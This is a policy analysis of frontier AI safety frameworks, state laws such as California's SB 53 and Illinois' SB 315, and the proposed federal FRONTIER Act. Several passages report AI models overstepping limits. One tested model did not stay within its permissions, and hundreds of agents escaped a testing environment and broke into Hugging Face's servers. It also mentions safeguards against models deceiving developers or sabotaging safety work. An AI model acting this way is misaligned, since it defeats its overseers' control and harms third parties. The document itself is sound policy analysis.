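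In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. This failure differs from crossing a capability threshold, because OpenAI's framework measures dangerous abilities and treats obedience as one of the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The framework gives no figure for how often a model may exceed its authority, so the decision rested on judgment. The decision was probably a good one, but different leadership could have released the model under the same framework.

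In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a more structured process, with safety reviews at each stage from research to release. The process also includes safety cases, which are structured written arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use. This should make OpenAI's decisions easier to examine afterwards, if it publishes enough of the arguments.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

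Anthropic's original policy had a simpler stop rule. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it cannot promise to take the industry-wide measures by itself.

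Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. A promise to pause at a threshold is also hard to apply when the company can't easily tell whether a model has reached it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

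Anthropic has kept part of the pledge. It will delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse. Neither condition looks likely to apply soon. OpenAI is too close behind Anthropic, or ahead of it, for the first to apply, and the second fails if even one competitor with such a model has not contained the risk.

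In October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of complaints about Anthropic, alleging that it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly steps the company had taken for safety, including supporting SB 53, delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests aggressively. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these steps came at substantial cost but still calls the company frustrating. The two lists are compatible, because evidence that Anthropic has often chosen to be careful does not settle Calvin's concern about what would make it careful if it chose otherwise.

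The collective action argument is reasonable, but every developer can make it. If each company will stop only when the others do, none will stop, however sincere they all are. Anthropic says in its policy that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers. The company's retreat is therefore some evidence for a federal law, though not necessarily for one that lets each developer write its own stop rule.

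The new policy was first seriously tested within nine months. The automated-research threshold is crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. This is a high threshold. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which is 81-fold growth.

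METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November and informed by access to non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models, and that the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, concluded that the model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but the distinction matters because some of the policy's duties, including compulsory outside review, apply when a model crosses the threshold.

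A finding like this could have forced a pause under the 2023 pledge, but under the current policy it triggers closer logging of internal work, ambitious security projects and more reporting. Anthropic still slowed down, moving the start of its next model's main training run from November to January and adopting a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same post. The gap between that and the 14 days Anthropic adopted alone is a fair measure of how much competition limits its caution.

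### Is a promise its author can rewrite a commitment?

Frontier safety frameworks do constrain developers in the short run. While a version is in force, employees can report breaches of it, journalists can compare it with what the company does, and managers have to explain themselves. Anthropic has admitted to finishing one round of tests three days late, a trivial lapse that nobody would have noticed without a written deadline. Publishing each new version with a list of changes also shows when a company weakens its commitments, which matters somewhat to staff and customers who chose the company for its caution.

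Over a longer period the record is much less reassuring, because developers tend to revise a rule just before it would take effect. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, about a week before first applying the standard to a model. It changed its definition of the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, then announced in November that it had met the threshold. The July change specified that AI must speed up overall progress, not just keep it steady while other sources of growth slow down. This clarification is defensible, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross.

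The timing could be innocent, since people find the flaws in a rule when they have to apply it, and a framework written in 2023 and never revised would by now be mostly useless. Some revisions have also made the rules stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Trust the power to demand outside reviews and to approve the reviewers, and in July it required itself to disclose when it redacts a public risk report. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, and it would be wrong to count every one as a weakening. But outsiders usually can't tell whether a company revised its framework to fix a flaw or to suit itself, and the company doesn't have to wait for anyone's agreement before the new text takes effect.

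Two of the leading companies have divided their promises in a way that limits what a statute requiring developers to follow their frameworks can enforce. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate compliance documents. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with California and European law, and kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, as a separate document. Companies understandably do not want to expose their most ambitious goals to fines. As a result, a regulator enforcing "the framework" may be enforcing the more modest document, while the promises that attracted public attention stay voluntary.

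## Where the law already requires these documents

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring both documents, and the later two each borrowed heavily from the one before. As of December 2026, only California's SB 53 is in force. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments she had negotiated with legislators, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White of the law firm Wiley. Illinois' SB 315 is the newest and strictest of the three. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

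| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Heavier duties for | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Framework | Publish, follow, review yearly | Publish and follow | Publish, follow, update yearly |
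| Transparency report | At or before deployment | At or before deployment | Before deployment |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on risk | None of its own | Yes, with confidential channels |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Separate figure for repeat violations |
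| Who enforces | Attorney General; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General; a new financial-services office writes rules | Attorney General and Illinois Emergency Management Agency |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's act does not cover companies that only license someone else's model or build products on it. A company that trains a frontier model, however, is very unlikely to fall outside all three laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws reach effectively any major frontier developer in the world, because they apply wherever people can use the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. If so, a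 federal law with the same contents would impose little extra burden on large developers, but it would also achieve little more than the existing laws unless it came with better enforcement.

### What a developer has to publish

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten matters, according to the text AGORA reproduces. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, protection of unreleased model weights, use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. A duty to describe an approach is weaker than a duty to have a good one, so a developer that never hired outside assessors could probably comply by saying so.

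A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Requiring a public justification partly addresses the complaint that developers rewrite their rules when the rules become inconvenient. But no official has to accept the justification, and a developer could follow a weaker rule for up to 30 days before anyone outside the company sees it.

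In the transparency report, every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A system card that contains all this information counts as the report.

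SB 53's rule on when to publish a report constrains developers more than its rules on what the report must contain. Under SB 53, Google would have had to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on the day of release, rather than three weeks later, if the model was above the compute threshold.

Under one of SB 53's more novel provisions, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets itself. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so the state may learn about a dangerous internal model before the public does. It is unclear whether anyone at the office can judge what the summaries mean.

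### Incidents, informants and fines

The states differ most visibly on how fast a developer must report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours, which Pozza and colleagues describe as a marked departure from California's deadline. Illinois also chose 72 hours, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*. From January, a developer operating in all three states will in practice work to the 72-hour deadline.

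The definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under this provision unless the theft led to someone's injury or death.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently without injuring anyone. Without an injury, a report is compulsory only if a model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, did so outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and thereby demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A competent lawyer could argue either side of whether the attack meets these conditions. New York's definition uses the same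 language about loss of control and deception, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so the state's shorter deadline doesn't make it any clearer whether a report is required.

Whistleblowers may therefore be more informative than developers' own reports. California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the statute. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting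 channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Illinois also provides for confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google. New York's amended act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and Latham & Watkins report a separate figure for repeat violations in Illinois. The penalty section of California's SB 53 covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that section.

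### Illinois' annual audits

Of these laws, only Illinois' would bring an outsider into the company to check its claims. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists requirements on access, reporting, record-keeping and publication of the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from relying on developers' own documents about themselves to independent verification.

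Without an audit, the California Attorney General can learn of a breach only from the company, an informant, a journalist or his own investigation. Many promises in a framework cover things the public cannot see, such as who has access to the model weights or whether a safety team finished its review before a launch. An auditor with access to internal records could check these in a few weeks. However, a developer could receive a clean report for following a weak framework, which might reassure the public more than it should.

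The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, and LegiScan labels its sponsorship broadly bipartisan. The vote suggests that Republicans don't reject an audit duty on principle, though it is only modest evidence about Congress because Illinois is heavily Democratic. Nobody has yet carried out one of these audits, and a federal law could displace the requirement before anyone does.

### Training data under AB 2013

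A separate California law, AB 2013, also took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data used to build generative AI systems. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it covers any such system made available since January 2022 and lists 12 categories of information. These include where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it includes synthetic data (data that another program generated).

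AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold, so it covers small companies that SB 53 does not. An author might use AB 2013's training-data summary to check whether a company trained on her novels, and a hospital might use it to check whether the data suits its patients, but the summary offers little information about bioweapons. A legislator could reasonably support this kind of disclosure and oppose the safety disclosures SB 53 requires, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse in an argument about "AI transparency". OpenAI and Anthropic have posted disclosures under AB 2013, according to Sokhansanj, a commentator at the Institute for Law & AI.

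### The European comparison

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All of them must publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California covers the same subjects in two separate statutes.

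A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter calls for a framework that sets out risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, when the provider will test, and who is responsible. It also calls for a model report with the provider's reasons and evidence for considering the model's risks acceptable. The report goes to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. California, by contrast, makes developers publish summaries but doesn't require them to give any agency the full assessment of a released model.

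Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the act and show by other means that it does.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times California's cap for one violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

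### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 seems to have made little visible difference at companies that already published frameworks and system cards, partly because the statute deliberately accepts those documents. Anthropic and OpenAI did add separate compliance documents. The larger changes are probably out of public view, such as the summaries of internal risk and the channels for whistleblowers. The Office of Emergency Services' first anonymized incident report isn't due until 2027, so there is no official count of incidents yet.

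The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety work. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

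OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said the model's system card had clarified it. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

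Calvin and the Midas Project have the stronger argument, at least on the principle. If a developer can decide what its framework means in a document it publishes on launch day, the framework doesn't bind it very much. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only the ban on misleading statements, not the duty to comply with the framework, so OpenAI would need a court to accept its reading of the text, even if it held that reading sincerely.

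No court has had to decide the question. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the complaint seems to have led to no public finding or penalty. A similar complaint would be harder to bring now because OpenAI keeps a separate framework for legal compliance. A critic would first have to show that the statute covers the document containing the broken promise.

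The state's first big case against a frontier developer used other legal grounds. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

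Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. The older laws allow stronger remedies. Under SB 53 the Attorney General can recover only a civil penalty, but in this suit he seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, an order to change how OpenAI works, and any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

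In his complaint, Bonta describes OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas as a smattering of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published detailed technical reports. If Bonta's description is roughly accurate, the attorney general still lacked the facts about the industry's most important incident after a year of mandatory disclosure, and had to sue to get them.

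Four days before the state's lawsuit, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so private groups have to sue under another law.

### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it, and a compulsory report is speech. As Lawfare explains in discussing the fight over AB 2013, the outcome of a challenge depends heavily on which of three standards a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny, the normal test for commercial speech, requires the law to directly advance a substantial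 interest without restricting or compelling much more speech than necessary.

The most lenient standard comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

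Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show the limits of *Zauderer*. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made large social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that the reports would force companies to reveal opinions on contentious political subjects, applied strict scrutiny and held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, the court reached a similar result on a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. It reasoned that the state was making companies give opinions about harm and then act as its censors.

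xAI's challenge to AB 2013 applies this line of argument to AI. In xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction, the company argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague on its face. It also argued that, as applied to xAI, the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. California answered that the law requires only factual and commercial information, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

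Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. His ruling, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), treats the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between xAI's model and a rival's. PPC Land reports that he applied intermediate scrutiny and rejected the trade-secret claim at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough. The state's win was narrow. MLex (2026) quotes Bernal as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", and Lawfare notes that he reviewed the law more closely than courts have traditionally reviewed disclosure rules.

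xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief in May. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* gives July deadlines for California's response and for outside groups' briefs. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speech against the government, took California's side and argued that states should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. AB 2013 stays in force during the appeal.

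In SB 53 and similar laws, the requirements to disclose plain facts, such as a release date, supported languages or the date of an incident, are the safest from legal challenge. Incident reports also go to an agency rather than to the public. Requirements to disclose facts about training data are slightly more vulnerable, mainly because the disclosures may reveal trade secrets. The bans on materially false statements are also fairly safe, since the First Amendment gives little protection to commercial deception.

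The duties most at risk are those that make a developer explain what it considers a catastrophic risk, whether its safeguards are adequate and why it changed its mind. Experts disagree sharply about these questions, so the explanations are hard to call "purely factual and uncontroversial". But the state has good answers. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and endorses no view of the danger. Whether a product helps people make nerve agents is also closer to an ordinary safety question than to a political dispute about hate speech. These duties would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, but a court that followed *NetChoice* closely might apply strict scrutiny instead.

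Legislators could reduce the First Amendment risk by asking developers only which tests they ran and how the models scored, not whether they consider the results acceptable. That would be a serious loss, because how a developer gets from test scores to a decision to release is already the hardest part of a system card for outsiders to follow. SB 53 has a severability clause, so a court could strike down the requirement for risk summaries and keep the one for incident reports. A federal law with the same duties would face the same problem, since the First Amendment also binds Congress, and Sokhansanj notes that developers could raise xAI's arguments against federal transparency rules.

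## The FRONTIER Act: duties that rise with the size of the developer

The FRONTIER Act would make most of California's disclosure duties federal and add heavier ones for the biggest developers. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of 4 June 2026.

### From the June draft to the July bill

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft in four parts: frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The frontier part required all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers also had to publish frameworks and undergo review by licensed outside reviewers twice a year. The same part protected whistleblowers. Much of this came from the laws of California and New York and from an Illinois bill then awaiting the governor's signature.

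The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers doubted it would get out of committee. Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the 74-page FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said in a press release, carried by Capitol Releases, that feedback had led the sponsors to narrow the preemption of state law and sharpen the rules on audits and reporting. The release quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wanted some flaws fixed.

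The July bill's main change in coverage is a new top tier of developers. The June draft would have required every large developer to get an adequacy assessment, an outside judgment of whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. The July bill requires that assessment only for the very largest developers. Other large developers need only a compliance audit, which checks whether they followed their own framework.

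The sponsors also moved oversight from CAISI to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint without a Senate vote. CAISI would have received $100 million a year, but the July bill authorizes no money for the Under Secretary's office beyond fees to cover the cost of registering developers. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. Until Congress funded the office through an ordinary spending bill, the Under Secretary would have to rely on whatever staff the department could spare.

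The June duties on disclosure and outside review would have expired after three years, while the July duties are permanent. An expiry date would force Congress to revisit a fast-moving subject, but it would also give developers less reason to build a compliance department.

The bill no longer has a whistleblower section. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. This is correct for violations, but an employee could probably report a critical safety incident through the confidential channel that the bill opens to the public. The bill would not stop the developer from firing that employee afterwards. The sponsors may have meant to leave the matter to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill that they had included in the June draft.

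### Three tiers, and three invented developers

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives sorts frontier developers by their revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months. Each developer must include its affiliates in the calculation and repeat it on the first day of every month. A very large developer has all the duties of smaller ones, plus additional duties.

| Tier | Test over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
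|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None; it has trained, or begun training, a frontier model | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; summaries of internal-use risk |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing adequacy assessments |

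Suppose that three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have each trained a frontier model.

Over 36 months, Alder spent $3 billion on AI and took in $40 million in revenue. Its spending is three times the threshold for a large developer, but its revenue is $10 million below the threshold, so it does not have to publish a framework, be audited or register. If its revenue later passes $50 million, it will have 90 days to publish a framework.

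Birch earned $300 million in each of the three years and spent $4 billion, which makes it a large developer under the federal bill. The bill is stricter than California's law for companies like Birch, because California's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue.

Cedar earned $30 billion and spent $25 billion, so it counts as very large and needs adequacy assessments. If it had spent $8 billion, it would be in the middle tier no matter how much it earned.

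The revenue test is meant to protect small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill would let smaller innovators build new technologies instead of navigating red tape. But a company that can spend $3 billion on AI could easily afford to write a framework, and someone could steal the weights of Alder's model on the day it finishes training.

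Anthropic's proposed policy framework would cover Alder. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. If Alder had spent $500 million, $800 million and $1.7 billion in successive years, the framework would cover it in the third year. If Congress replaced "both" with "either" in the FRONTIER Act, it would also need to raise the revenue figure, because otherwise every frontier developer with $50 million in revenue would count as large.

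The bill's definition of an affiliate probably contains a mistake. It covers control "through an intermediary", whereas the usual legal formula covers direct control too. If a supermarket chain owned Alder, the chain's grocery sales ought to count and make Alder a large developer, since the bill measures gross revenue from any source. Read literally, though, the definition includes those sales if the chain owns Alder through a holding company but not if it owns Alder outright. A court might read the definition more sensibly, but the committee could easily correct it first.

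### The framework and its federal minimum

A large developer would have to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that applies to all its frontier models. The framework is due a year after enactment, or 90 days after the developer first becomes large, whichever is later. It has to explain how the developer handles nine matters:

- adopting widely accepted standards and best practices for reducing risk;
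- setting the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- assessing each model against those thresholds;
- using the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally;
- having outsiders assess the risk of crossing a threshold and how well the safeguards work;
- updating the framework, and deciding which changes to a model call for new disclosure;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
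- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- managing the company so that people follow the framework.

California's list has ten items, including separate ones for safeguards and for the risks of internal use. The federal list mentions internal use only as a decision to be made after testing, and it has no item for safeguards. One federal item refers to "such mitigation", but no earlier item describes any, so the drafters may have accidentally dropped an item while shortening the list. A court would probably expect a framework to include safeguards, because the bill defines one as a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, but safeguards are important enough that the bill should list them explicitly.

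The more important difference from California is that a federal official would set minimum requirements. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, SB 53 prescribed no particular standards and simply required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would issue regulations on each of the nine matters within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. Developers would then have about six months to finish their frameworks.

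These regulations could make frameworks much stronger, for example by requiring thresholds specific enough for an outsider to apply, or by making a developer state in advance what it will do if its safeguards are not ready. They could also do little more than list the headings a framework must include. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow", and the bill doesn't say whether a minimum requirement may limit how much risk a developer accepts.

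It is also unclear whether the minimum would be enforceable. According to the summary, frameworks must conform to the regulations, but the duty in the bill lists the nine matters with no reference to regulations. Fines apply to violations of section 4, which contains that duty, while the power to set minimum requirements is in section 3. A developer with a weak framework could argue that it had covered all nine matters and so complied with section 4. The sponsors' intention is fairly clear, and adding one sentence to the bill would settle the question.

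### Transparency reports and what they can leave out

Alder, Birch and Cedar would each have to publish a transparency report by the time they release a frontier model. The same applies to a substantial modification, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment. This duty has no start date, so it would begin on enactment.

A report has eleven items. Seven are basic facts: a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, its types of output, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and any substantial modification. The other four cover every assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside involvement, and any other steps the developer took under its framework. The report must also be machine-readable, which would help people compare developers.

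In California, only large developers have to disclose their risk assessments. The federal bill requires all eleven items from every frontier developer, but it covers only assessments that a developer conducted "pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue", and Alder has no framework. If Alder tested whether its model could help someone make nerve agents and got alarming results, it could apparently leave them out of its report. The report would still list the languages the model supports and state whether outsiders helped to assess it.

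A developer may also delay publication if it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary receives the report on time. This exception could cover a product like OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which only a small group of vetted customers can use. The public might therefore learn about the most dangerous models later than other models, though the government would still know about them.

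Developers may redact trade secrets, details of their safeguards and cybersecurity, and anything that would endanger public safety or national security. As in California, they have to describe and justify the redactions and keep the redacted text for five years. The federal bill also makes them send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which would let someone outside the company check whether it redacted something only because it was embarrassing. This works only for documents that a developer publishes in part. OpenAI summarized its Safeguards Report for GPT-6 Astra in the system card and kept the report private. The rule probably wouldn't require OpenAI to hand over the report, because a summary doesn't count as a redaction.

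The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements is narrower than California's. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The federal ban covers only statements in a transparency report, and only if the developer makes them knowingly. If Cedar's chief executive told a conference that its model could not help anyone make a nerve agent, while knowing that the company's tests showed otherwise, California's law would cover the statement. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the statement was not in a transparency report.

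Other rules fill some of the gap. A developer that falsely claims in its framework to guard its weights around the clock would violate the duty to comply with the framework. Federal criminal law already forbids knowingly false statements to federal agencies, which would cover incident reports. A developer that weakens its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, but nothing in the bill penalizes a dishonest one. The ban also has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which seems almost redundant because the ban applies only to people who know their statements are inaccurate.

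### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending, but could not lower any of them. This conflicts with the bill's own criteria, under which the Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold so that the law covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others. If Alder turned out to be dangerous, covering it would require a revenue threshold below $40 million, which the Under Secretary could not set.

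The sponsors have a reasonable motive. Small developers can be sure that no official will extend the heavier duties to them, and a legislator who distrusts regulators can vote for the bill knowing that it will cover more companies only if Congress agrees or the industry grows. Some power to raise the thresholds is also sensible, because inflation and bigger training budgets will bring more companies over them if they stay fixed.

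The drawback is that regulators couldn't respond if training came to require less computation. If a developer in 2029 needed only half of 10^26 operations to match the best models of 2026, it would not even have to produce a transparency report. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide whether to raise them. California's yearly review is better because the Department of Technology can recommend changes in either direction, and it is still modest because the legislature decides whether to adopt them. A similar federal duty to tell Congress when a threshold is too high would preserve the sponsors' promise to small companies.

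### Internal use, registration and fines

At least every three months, a large developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. California has almost the same rule, but it lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while the federal bill would require the Under Secretary to agree to any other schedule.

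Under the bill, only officials who need to see these summaries or the incident reports would have access to them. The bill explicitly exempts adequacy assessments from the Freedom of Information Act but not these documents, although that Act's general protection for confidential business information would probably cover most of their contents. State attorneys general could choose to receive both. This might have helped California's attorney general, who resorted to subpoenas and then a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack.

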